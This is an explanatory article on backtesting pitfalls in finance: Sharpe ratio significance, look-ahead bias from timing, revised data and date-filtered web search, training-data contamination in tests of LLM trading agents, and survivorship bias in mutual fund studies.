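# Backtesting Pitfalls in Finance and Data Contamination in Tests of AI Trading Agents

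## Backtests, Sharpe ratios and training cutoffs

A backtest estimates how a trading strategy would have performed by simulating it on past data. Investment firms run backtests before they invest in a strategy, and academics run them to test theories about what moves prices. Since about 2023, computer scientists have also used them to test how well large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, can trade. Backtests take little time or money, but it is easy to accidentally produce one that overstates a strategy's performance. Researchers in quantitative finance, the part of the investment business that trades by statistical rules, have studied these errors for decades. Backtests of LLMs have an additional problem called data contamination, which means that the model's training data may include what happened during the test period.

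### One trade in a backtest

A simple trading rule might be to buy, at the end of each month, whichever of five stocks rose most over the previous six months, and hold it for a month. To backtest the rule, a program goes through old price records month by month and simulates the trades.

Suppose the simulation has reached Friday 29 March 2019. This is the decision date, when the program chooses a trade, and it may use only information that was public by then. It compares the six-month returns of the five stocks and finds that stock C has the highest. Stock C closed that day at $49.60, but the program needs the closing prices to choose, and the market is shut by the time it has them. The earliest price it could have traded at is Monday's opening price of $50.00, so this is the fill price. After the close on 30 April, the rule picks a different stock, and the program sells C the next morning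 at $52.00.

Trading also costs money. If the broker's fee and the gap between buying and selling prices take 0.1% each way, a share costs $50.05 and brings in about $51.95, a return of 3.8%. A program that bought at Friday's close and left out the costs would report 4.8% on the same trade. Repeated every month, this error would add more than 12 percentage points a year to the strategy's reported return.

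### Return, risk and alpha

Ten years of this produce 120 monthly returns, which are the percentage gains or losses for each month. Their volatility is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. Investors usually want to know both the average return and the volatility, because doubling a bet with borrowed money doubles both the gains and the swings. The Sharpe ratio, which the economist William F. Sharpe introduced in 1966, is the average return above the risk-free rate (what short-term government debt pays) divided by the volatility of that excess return. If the rule averages 9% a year, the risk-free rate is 3% and the volatility is 10%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.6. Sharpe ratios here are annual unless otherwise noted.

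A good Sharpe ratio can still come from nothing more than owning stocks while stocks were rising. Market exposure, usually called beta, measures how far a strategy tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%. Alpha is the part of the return that remains after subtracting what the exposure would have earned:

strategy return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) + noise

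If the market beat government bills by 5% a year and the rule had a beta of 0.8, market exposure would explain 4 of the rule's 6 points of excess return, leaving an alpha of 2%. An investor could have earned those 4 points from an index fund at almost no cost. Even 2% may be too high, because buying recent winners is a well-known style of investing, and analysts normally subtract the return on common styles too before calling the remainder alpha.

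### How uncertain a Sharpe ratio is

A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate from a limited sample, and often a poor one. The average of T yearly returns has a standard error of the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the result stands from zero relative to the noise, and the algebra reduces to

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

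Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, rearrange the same relation to give the Sharpe ratio as the t-statistic divided by √T. By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously when its t-statistic reaches 2. A strategy with no true return would have a t-statistic at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

By the formula, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2 ÷ 0.6)², or about eleven, years of data for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. Even then, the measured t-statistic has only about a 50% chance of reaching 2, because the measured ratio will fall below its expected value about half the time. A true ratio of 1 needs four years of data, and a true ratio of 0.3 needs about forty-four. A measured ratio of 0.6 over one year is compatible with a true ratio between roughly −1.4 and 2.6.

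All this assumes that one month's return doesn't help predict the next. If good months tend to follow good months, yearly returns vary more than the monthly figures suggest, and the usual shortcut of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 overstates the annual ratio. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) derived the correct conversion and found that the shortcut could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls the ratio the dominant measure of investment skill and lists five errors that still recur in its use, including reporting the ratio without its statistical significance.

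### Trading agents and the training cutoff

An LLM trading agent replaces the six-month rule with a language model. Each day, or at another chosen interval, a program sends the model a prompt containing recent prices, news and the current portfolio. The model replies with orders, such as selling ten shares of one company and buying twenty of another. The program fills the orders, updates the portfolio and writes the next prompt. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides such systems into perception (taking in market data and text), memory of earlier decisions, reasoning and execution. Some designs use several copies of a model, each with a different role, to discuss a trade before it is placed.

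Running the model adds a cost that the six-month rule doesn't have. In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) estimate it at roughly $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision for a system of seven agents. This is negligible for a large fund, but on a $10,000 account it comes to between 1% and 5% of the account's value a year.

The more awkward difference is that the model may have been trained on information from after the simulated trade. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data are supposed to contain nothing. The six-month rule uses no data from April 2019 to make a decision in March 2019. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 may have been trained on the April news, the earnings reports that followed and years of commentary on which companies did well. Stated cutoffs may also be unreliable. *Evaluating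 LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points to cases in which models gave specific information about events later than their stated cutoff.

A backtest can therefore use data from before or after the model's training cutoff. StockBench, a benchmark that Nguyen and Pham describe, used data from after the cutoff, covering March to July 2025, on stocks from the Dow Jones index of large US companies. Most agents did no better than buying the stocks and holding them. The training data of later models may cover those months, however, so the same test may not be free of contamination for them. A live evaluation avoids this problem by testing the agent on markets as they unfold, when the outcomes don't yet exist, but it takes much longer. A backtest can cover ten years in an afternoon, whereas a live test of an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1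 would need four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and the model will probably have been replaced by then.

Nguyen and Pham collected the reported figures for eight trading agent systems. One of them, TradingAgents, shows Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 from a test that ran from January to March 2024. Over a quarter of a year, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2, so even the lowest of these figures has a t-statistic near 2.8 and passes the conventional test. But passing only indicates that the average return differs from zero, and a rising market is enough to cause that. Nguyen and Pham attribute the figures to a short, favourable period, a criticism that is more about a lack of alpha than about noise.

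QuantAgents, another system in their table, has both backtest and live trading results. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.11 in a backtest on US technology-heavy stocks over 2021 to 2023, and between 1.76 and 2.02 in live trading on mainland Chinese and Hong Kong markets from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The two records are too short to tell whether the backtest was inflated or the drop was due to luck, because with at most nine months of live data the gap is only about one standard error. The markets and years also differ, which could explain some of the drop.

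### Information, inclusion and attempts

Readers of an impressive backtest need to check what information each decision used, which stocks or agents the test included, and how many attempts came before the reported one. A backtest that passes one of these checks can still fail another.

Look-ahead bias comes from using information that was not available at the decision date. The careless program above did this on a small scale when it used a closing price to choose a trade and then traded at that same price. Company accounts corrected months later cause the same bias when a backtest treats the corrected figures as if they had been available from the start. A language model can also hold later information in its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, 2026) treats this memory as a form of look-ahead bias that needs its own remedy. It is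 harder to remove than the older forms because a researcher can delete entries dated after March 2019 from a price file, but the information in a model's weights is not labelled by date.

Survivorship bias comes from the choice of what to include in a test. If the five stocks used to test the six-month rule came from today's list of large companies, none of them can have gone bankrupt since 2019, so the backtest leaves out any losses the rule would have taken on stocks that failed. Rankings of trading agents can have the same bias if they drop models that their makers have retired.

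Testing many versions of a strategy on the same data leads to backtest overfitting. For example, a rule may look back six months because its author also tried three, nine and twelve, and six did best. Each version tested on the data is a trial, even if the result is never published. Harvey and Liu show how more trials weaken the conventional significance threshold. One worthless strategy has a 5% chance of reaching a t-statistic of about 2 in either direction, but with ten independent worthless strategies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The slides for *Lucky Factors* (Harvey, 2015) show a strategy that looks very good alone, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, a t-statistic of 2.91 and tolerable losses, then place it among 200 random series whose true average return is zero. The chance that at least one of 200 such series does that well is roughly one in three. Corrections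 such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's record with what the best of the recorded trials would reach by luck, all depend on someone having counted the trials.

### How often papers discuss these problems

The literature on language models in finance grew from 36 papers in 2023 to 250 in 2025. Kong and colleagues read 164 papers on the subject from the main programmes of leading conferences in those years and noted which of five biases each one mentioned.

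| Bias | What goes wrong | Papers that mention it (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Results leave out trading costs, the cost of running the model, or delay | 46 (28.0%) |
| Look-ahead | The system uses information from after the decision date | 44 (26.8%) |
| Objective | Training rewards confident answers over admitted uncertainty | 20 (12.2%) |
| Narrative | The model gives a fluent explanation that the evidence does not support | 19 (11.6%) |
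| Survivorship | The test leaves out companies that failed or left the market | 2 (1.2%) |

The survivorship figure probably overstates the neglect among trading papers. In the wider collection of 390 papers that the 164 come from, about 40% concern datasets, benchmarks or financial reasoning, and only 54 papers concern agents. A paper on reading company filings may not use a list of tradable stocks, so survivorship bias may not apply to it. Counting every mention has the opposite effect, because researchers can mention the problem without doing anything about it. Lack of awareness does not seem to be the main cause of the neglect, at least for look-ahead bias. Kong and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, and 62% of the 50 who completed the survey called themselves very or extremely familiar with that bias. Half named the lack of evaluation tools as the biggest obstacle to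 dealing with such biases.

Reporting looks better in a newer count by Xia and colleagues, who examined 80 systems that place orders in a simulated or live market. Of these, 50 report how they separated their data by date, 48 how they handled the choice of stocks, and 47 what trading costs they assumed. Nearly all of the good reporting comes from the 61 systems that their search added between March and September 2026. Of those 61, 47 describe how they handled the choice of stocks, compared with 1 of the 19 found earlier. Xia and colleagues caution against reading this as progress, because they searched different databases for the two groups and audited only the earlier coding. A system can also separate its data by date and still be tested on a period before the model's training cutoff.

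Nguyen and Pham applied a stricter test to their eight systems. They graded each on whether it controlled for contamination, used the stock list as it stood at the time, reported several test periods, subtracted costs and covered more than one kind of market. No system met more than two of these five standards. Neither the standards nor the five biases in the review by Kong and colleagues cover how many trials were run to produce a reported result.

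## Look-ahead bias in data, code and search tools

One way to test a backtest for look-ahead bias is to alter the data released after a decision and run the program again. For the trade that the six-month rule chose on 29 March 2019, this means altering every price, report and headline that came out after that moment. If the program now picks a different stock, later information affected the decision. A backtest is free of look-ahead bias if no such alteration could change any of its decisions.

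Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, makes this exact with an idea from computer security. A program has the property of non-interference if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. Fonseca treats everything after the decision date as the secret input and the trade as the public output. Each piece of data has a reference time, which is the moment or period it describes, and an availability time, which is when people could first know it. Let I and I′ be two versions of the data that match in everything available by time t and may differ in any way after that. A program is free of look-ahead if

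decision at t using I = decision at t using I′

for every t and every such pair. Reference time plays no part in this, and many leaks come from programs that go by it.

### Company accounts and revised figures

Suppose a company's first quarter ends on 31 March and the company announces its earnings on 2 May. A database may file the earnings under 31 March, the end of the quarter. A backtest that reads them on 1 April uses them a month before they were announced. It fails the test above, because different earnings on 2 May would have changed the April trade. *A growth adjusted price-earnings ratio* (2020) warns that a researcher who forms portfolios straight after a December year-end is likewise using annual figures that investors did not yet have.

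The best correction is to date each figure by when it was announced. If the database doesn't record that date, researchers assume a reporting lag. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), which trains a trading program on US company data, makes each financial statement available 60 days after the period ends, and earnings announced after the market closes available the next business day. Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts waited six months after the financial year-end in a 2016 study of 36 accounting-based strategies, which CXO Advisory summarises. Sixty days can be too short, because US rules give the smallest listed companies 90 days to file an annual report. Six months is safer, but it withholds figures that investors had at the time, so it may understate the performance of a strategy that depends on recent accounts.

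A lag doesn't help when the number itself changes later. Enron, the US energy company, restated several years of earnings as it collapsed, and many data repositories no longer report the original values, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A backtest that uses the corrected earnings would avoid Enron's shares because of information that investors didn't have at the time. Economic statistics cause this problem more often because they are routinely revised. If a statistics office first reports growth of 2.0% for a quarter and a year later cuts it to 0.8%, a rule that sells stocks whenever growth falls below 1% will sell in a backtest that uses the revised figure, though it would have held them in real life. The revised figure describes the economy better, but it is the wrong input for the simulation because it wasn't available when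 the rule would have been applied.

Point-in-time databases solve this problem by storing every version of a figure with the date it appeared. The backtest then retrieves the latest version available on the decision date. Under Fonseca's definition, this lookup is clean even though the database also holds later versions, because changing those versions cannot change the result.

Adjusting past share prices for stock splits can also introduce look-ahead bias. Suppose a stock trades at $100 in 2019 and splits ten for one in 2022, so that each old share becomes ten new ones. Price histories often divide the earlier prices by ten, since the split would otherwise look like a 90% loss. A rule that buys stocks under $20 would then buy this one in 2019 because of a split three years later. Rules that use only percentage changes avoid this problem because the factor of ten cancels. *Adjustment-Anchor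 Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) gives a way to check which trading formulas have the problem and describes two fixes to the data, either scaling prices from the date the stock was first listed or keeping dated versions of the price history. The same problem affects language models if a prompt lists adjusted price levels.

Even a change of method can alter historical data. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) maintains the standard database of US stock returns. Its newer version assumes that investors reinvest a dividend on the day the share starts trading without it, while the older version assumed that they reinvested it at the end of the month. According to *Rewriting CRSP History* (2026), this and some smaller changes altered 9.6% of all monthly returns by at least 0.01 percentage points, and the average change among those returns was 0.22 points. This isn't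 look-ahead bias, since neither version uses later events. But a researcher who reruns an old backtest with the same code can get a different answer, which is another reason to keep dated copies of the data.

In *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, Banz and Breen (1986) compared portfolios chosen from two databases of company accounts. One was the standard version of Compustat, which is widely used and covers US companies. The other was free of both look-ahead bias and the bias that comes from choosing companies after the fact. They found that the two sets of portfolios had significantly different returns, which led to different conclusions about the hypothesis they were testing. Because the second database was free of both biases, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in returns came from look-ahead bias.

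An older result suggests the effect could be very large. Henry Latané and Charles Jones reported returns of about 40% from trading on earnings surprises, the differences between a company's actual and forecast earnings. When Reinganum (1981) tested the idea with earnings from the *Wall Street Journal* instead of Compustat, the abnormal return disappeared. But the two studies differed in other ways, so timing may explain only part of the drop.

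### Signals and fills on the same day

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement by starting from a backtest with correct timing, breaking one rule at a time, and recording how much the Sharpe ratio changes. In the correct version, a model scores every stock using information available by the close of day t. The backtest then buys the top 10% of stocks in equal amounts at the next morning's open and charges trading costs of 0.05%. The tests cover 439 large US stocks and 186 large Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024.

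They used six families of model. Momentum is a fixed rule that ranks stocks by their return over the last 20 days. The others learn from past data: ridge regression (a linear model), LightGBM (decision trees), a small neural network that also gets data on related stocks, and two networks for sequences, an LSTM and a transformer. The five timing errors were these:

- **Centred averages.** A trailing seven-day average covers today and the six days before it. A centred one covers today and three days on either side, which makes a smooth chart but uses prices that don't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by shifting each window three days forward.
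- **Same-day open.** The model sees the whole of day t, including its high, low, close and volume, and the backtest buys at that day's open.
- **Same-day close.** The model uses the closing price, and the backtest buys at that same price.
- **Full-sample scaling.** Models usually work better if each input has an average of zero and a standard spread. This version calculates the average and spread from the entire history, including the test years.
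- **Future correlations.** The estimate of which stocks move together uses returns from both before and after the date.

The table gives the correct Sharpe ratio for models that predict returns five days ahead, and the amount each error adds to it.

| | Momentum, US | LSTM, US | Ridge, US | Ridge, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct timing | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Centred averages | 0.00 | +4.67 | +19.43 | +21.70 |
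| Same-day open | +5.41 | +4.26 | +21.65 | +26.16 |
| Same-day close | +0.03 | +0.21 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Full-sample scaling | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Future correlations | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Both large errors feed the model most of the return it is about to earn. A purchase at Monday's open earns Monday's price change from open to close, which a model can calculate if its inputs include Monday's close. A window shifted three days forward also covers the days just after the purchase. Centred averages don't affect momentum because its 20-day return doesn't use them, but the same-day open raises its Sharpe ratio by more than 5, since a stock that jumped on Monday is more likely to be among the top risers. As a check, Zhang and colleagues withheld all post-open data from the ridge model for 2024. Its Sharpe ratio under the same-day-open error fell by 35 in the US and 20 in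 China.

Across all models and both markets, the three weak errors changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.31 and +0.48, and the average change was about 0.1 or less. Buying at the same close is impossible in practice, but today's closing price is little help in predicting whether a stock will open higher or lower tomorrow. In the earlier example, stock C rose from $49.60 to $50.00 overnight, which made that trade look better than it was, but over hundreds of stocks and nine years such jumps mostly cancel out.

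Fonseca's definition therefore doesn't measure how serious a violation is, since full-sample scaling and using the same-day open both fail it. A Sharpe ratio of 20 is easy to catch because hardly any real strategy comes near it. The LSTM's gain of 4 or 5 points is more dangerous because it could be mistaken for the result of a very good model. Zhang and colleagues tested one error at a time on daily prices, so their results don't cover errors that reinforce each other.

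Full-sample statistics can do more damage when a researcher uses them to throw out data. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines bond-strategy studies that drop or cap extreme monthly returns using cutoffs calculated from the whole history. The bond data contain 15 monthly returns below −95% and 385 above 95%. If a study deletes a month in which a bond lost 96%, the backtest has in effect avoided the bond because of a loss that hadn't happened yet. The correction is to use cutoffs known when the portfolio is formed, and the paper measures the bias as the reported return minus the return an investor could have earned with those cutoffs.

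A backtest avoids look-ahead bias in prices by using only trailing windows and filling each order at the first price after the decision, which is usually the next open in a daily backtest.

### News by date and by minute

Buying at the same close did little harm when the model used only prices, but it does much more when the model also uses news, because companies often announce results after the market closes. US stock markets close at 16:00 New York time. If a headline comes out at 16:05 and the backtest matches news to prices by calendar date, it pairs the headline with a closing price from five minutes earlier. A simulated trade at that close then uses news that didn't exist yet.

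Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect while building rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three years of the US stock market for LLM agents. The test used a simple rule, with no language model, that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade over 444 trades when Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded from close to close. When Wang released each headline at its actual publication time and traded from the next open, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

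The 178 headlines published after the close caused the difference. Trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points each when matched by date, but lost 8.3 when replayed by publication time. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the date-matched version lost about 15 basis points each, so the after-close headlines supplied all of the apparent profit.

The same thing happened across different kinds of news. Wang used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to sort headlines from the three years into 11 types, and separated good news from bad within each type, for a total of 22 categories. Five of the 22 seemed to predict the next day's return, with a t-statistic of at least 2, when headlines were matched to returns by date, but none did when they were replayed by publication time. For example, the apparent gain from betting against a stock after bad earnings news was 0.79%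 by date but 0.08% by publication time. The size of the error depends on the kind of news a strategy uses, because about 39% of earnings headlines came out after the market closed, compared with only 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings.

Wang also gave LLM agents the evening headlines before they made their decisions, but still filled their orders at the next open. Over 18 pairs of runs, the agents with early news returned 1.4 percentage points less than those without it (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9), so the leak brought no measurable profit. The price had already moved by the next open. Filling orders at the next open can therefore limit the damage from badly timed news, though the agent still bases its decisions on information it shouldn't have.

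The correction is to store news with its publication time and release it to the agent only after that time. In rta-bench-1, a headline must come out strictly before the close to count for that day's decision. If a headline has a date but no time, the benchmark treats it as published at the end of the day. If the time has no time zone, the benchmark assumes New York time, so a headline stamped in London time would appear a few hours late. Any mistake of this kind withholds news from the agent rather than leaking it.

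### Checking a whole backtest

Even when the rules are correct, the code that applies them can have bugs. Wang's check for such bugs applies the definition directly. It makes three copies of the market data, each with a different cutoff day, and replaces every price and headline after the cutoff with random ones. The program then replays the agent's recorded replies on each copy and compares the resulting prompts with the originals. Every prompt up to the cutoff must match character for character. The check takes little compute because it doesn't call the language model again. Comparing prompts is also stricter than comparing trades, because a leak can change a day's prompt without changing that day's order.

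Wang tested the check by planting four leaks in recorded runs:

- headlines matched by calendar date
- the next day's return added to the prompt
- headline times read four hours early
- one headline in twenty dated three days early

With four runs in each of the three years, this made 48 tests. The check caught 36. All 12 misses were in 2026, where it found only the headlines dated three days early.

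The cause was the choice of cut days. The software placed them 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, but the agent made a decision only at every fifth close. A leak that lasts one evening changes a prompt only on the evening of a decision, so the check can detect it only if a cut falls on a decision day. Two of the three cuts did in 2022, one in 2020 and none in 2026. If cut days fall at random, three cuts will all miss the decision days about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). After Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays without a planted leak.

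Moving the cuts fixed this gap, but this kind of check can't prove that a backtest has no look-ahead bias. It tries only a few changes to future data on a few dates, and a leak may show up only with other changes or dates. Suppose a rule sells a stock if tomorrow's price is below $20. If the real price and the random replacements are all above $20, the trade stays the same and the check misses the leak.

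Fonseca shows that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it uses future data. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a backtest could run another program in the background, one step per trading day. If that program ever stops, the backtest relabels tomorrow's price as available today and trades on it. Otherwise it never uses tomorrow's price. Checking whether this backtest is clean therefore requires knowing whether the background program ever stops. Trying enough cases will always reveal a leak if there is one, but for some clean backtests, no number of cases can prove that there is no leak.

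The difficulty arises when the values of some data determine when other data become available. Real trading systems have little need for this, because the publication schedule sets the availability time. If a system's availability times don't depend on data values, Fonseca's checker can certify that the system is free of look-ahead bias without running it. The checker labels each value with the latest availability time of any data used to compute it. An average of three prices gets the time of the latest price, and relabelling a value with an earlier date doesn't change its availability time. A decision at time t passes only if everything it uses was available by t. The work of checking grows in proportion to the size of the program.

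In a test on 53 small programs, the checker caught all 33 that leaked. A method much like Wang's, which changes future data and compares the results, missed 18 of those 33. The checker also wrongly rejected 15 of the 20 clean programs. It doesn't look inside calculations, so it rejects a program that subtracts tomorrow's price from itself, even though the answer is always zero. Fonseca built the examples to be difficult for each method, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary backtests. The guarantee holds only if the availability times in the data are right and the backtest is written in Fonseca's small formal language, since the checker doesn't read ordinary Python.

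### Search engines and document stores

Many LLM agents can search for information, so a backtest has to stop them from finding pages written after the decision date. The usual method is a search engine's date filter. Paleka and colleagues explain that this fails because websites update pages without changing the publication date, old articles carry sidebars with current news, and the search engine may have the wrong date. In one of their examples, a search restricted to January through September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

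El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 Google results for each, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo. A language model rated how much information from after that day each page revealed.

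| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that states the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some leaks are hard to spot. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter let through a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that mentioned no war, which more or less gives the answer. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date as well would not have caught it. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because websites had had longer to update them. A backtest over many years would therefore leak most in its earliest years.

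To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave the pages to the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and calculated its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. Clean pages barely helped, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from leaks. Each of the 93 questions in the test had at least one page that gave away the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, so the two results may not be independent. None of the questions involved trading, but an agent that looks up a company through the same search engines is exposed to the same kind of leak.

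One common remedy is to have a second model read the results and remove any that mention later events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested such a filter against the judgement of a different model. The filter removed 320 of 341 leaks, but also 577 clean results (30% of the clean ones). About 1.5% of the results it kept still leaked. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing LLM forecasters, found a similar rate of 1.37% in a sample of 10,000 filtered results. These rates are low per result, but an agent that read 50 results per decision would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks were spread evenly among the results.

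Removing pages can also introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have suggested the wrong outcome before its website updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the original version and been misled, but the filter removes the updated page, so the model avoids that mistake.

The order of search results can leak information even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Each page may well have existed by 2018, but the search engine that ranked them had learned from later clicks and links. The list of results fails Fonseca's definition because a different history after 2018 would have changed it.

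The more reliable correction is an archive of pages saved on known dates, with a search tool that looks only inside it. Kong and colleagues recommend such snapshots for finance, or document stores that keep every version with its date. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend frozen archives, but didn't test how well they work. The search tool must also rank results without using later knowledge. For this, Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple method based on counting words, or a language model that predates the test, and accept that either may find worse results. For a trading agent, the easiest option may be to switch off web search and supply a news feed with publication times, as rta-bench-1 does.

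These corrections control what goes into the program, so they work for an LLM agent just as they do for the six-month rule, but they don't affect what the model learned in training. Wang's check compares prompts, and a prompt for February 2020 is the same whether or not the model was trained on text about the crash that followed. Fonseca's proof assumes that each calculation uses only the values passed to it, which isn't true of a model trained on later text. The checker can reject an agent whose search tool has no date limit, but it can't inspect the model's weights.

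## Survivorship bias in stocks, funds and model rankings

A backtest can pass Wang's look-ahead check even if its list of stocks was chosen with hindsight, because the check alters later prices and headlines but not the list. If someone picked the companies in 2026 because they were large by then, a simulated trade in 2020 may use only 2020 data and still be a choice among companies already known to have done well.

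Survivorship bias arises when a test covers only the stocks, funds or models that lasted, and lasting depended on how well they did. Statisticians call this conditioning on an outcome. If a share d of the original group has disappeared, the average for the whole group is (1 − d) times the survivors' average plus d times the average of those that disappeared. Subtracting this from the survivors' average gives

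bias = d × (survivors' average − average of those that disappeared)

The bias is zero if both groups performed equally well, however many disappeared.

Suppose ten funds return 12%, 10%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 4%, 0%, −2% and −4% in one year, an average of 5%. The three worst then close. A database that keeps closed funds still shows 5% for that year, but a database of only open funds shows 8%, because it leaves out three funds that averaged −2%. The formula gives the same gap of 0.3 × (8 − (−2)) = 3 percentage points. An investor who picked one of the ten at random could expect 5% that year. Making sure that the trading rule uses only data available on each date would not correct the 8%.

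Published averages have shifted in this way. Swedroe, in *How Survivorship Biases Happen*, describes a study by the fund data company Lipper of the 568 stock funds that existed in 1986. Those funds returned an average of 13.4% that year. Ten years later, 24% of them had disappeared, and the average 1986 return of the rest was 14.7%. If every fund counts equally, the formula implies that the missing funds returned an average of about 9.3% in 1986.

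### How large the bias is in mutual funds

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured survivorship bias by following the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. Carhart (1997) reports in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* that their estimates of the bias ranged from zero to 2% a year, depending on the model they used to measure performance.

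Carhart also cites other estimates of the bias. Burton Malkiel found 1.4% a year among funds that survived ten years, and Stephen Brown and William Goetzmann found 0.8% over a similar period. Two studies that calculated returns before fees from the funds' stock holdings found only 0.2%. Fees may explain much of the difference between these estimates, since Malkiel attributed about one percentage point of his to differences in expenses.

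The published version of Carhart's paper, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covers 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. They built every survivors-only sample a researcher could have drawn from these data and compared each one with the full record. The table shows rounded average yearly returns relative to funds with the same investment objective.

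| Length of sample | Survivors only | All funds | Bias per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66% |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94% |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06% |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds usually close after several poor years rather than one. Suppose a fund closes when its two-year return falls below some threshold. Its 1980 return then affects whether it closes at the end of 1980 and again at the end of 1981, while a return from the last year of the sample affects only one such decision. More of the poor returns are therefore missing from earlier years, and a long sample contains more of those years. Carhart and colleagues checked this with simulated funds, of which 3.5% closed each year. The bias was 0.40% at every sample length when closure depended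 on one year's return, but rose from 0.20% in a one-year sample to 0.66% in a thirty-year sample when closure depended on five years' returns.

Poor funds still disappear faster than good ones. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US stock funds merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* puts the median fund's alpha from 1991 to 2020 at −0.84% a year among surviving funds and −1.44% among all funds. Dimensional has an interest in the result because it sells funds that compete with active managers, but the gap of 0.60 percentage points a year is well within the range of academic estimates.

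Returns have little influence on which bond funds close. Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens (2011), in *Bond fund disappearance*, studied 3,192 US bond funds and found that small size was the main reason funds disappeared. As the formula predicts, survivorship bias was small in absolute terms, but it still overstated average performance by up to 40% because the average itself was small.

### Luck that looks like skill

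Leaving out closed funds can also make it look as if past winners keep winning. Suppose there are 80 fund managers with no skill. Each year, 40 cautious managers either gain or lose 2%, and 40 bold managers either gain or lose 20%, with equal probability. A fund closes if it loses 20%. About 20 bold funds close after the first year and another 10 after the second. The 10 bold funds still open gained 20% in both years, so a study of survivors finds that the best funds of the first year were also the best of the second. This pattern disappears when closed funds are included, because about half of the 20 bold funds that won in the first year lost 20% in the second, making the group's average return that year about zero.

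Several studies had already reported that good fund performance persists when Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) published *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. They used numerical examples to show that survivorship could produce an effect strong enough to explain that evidence.

The example depends on funds closing after a single bad year. If funds close only after two bad years, those that lost twice disappear, and a larger share of the survivors are funds that switched between losing and winning. Performance then looks less persistent than it is. Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, simulated funds to match the US industry and found that this effect dominates even when some funds are more volatile than others.

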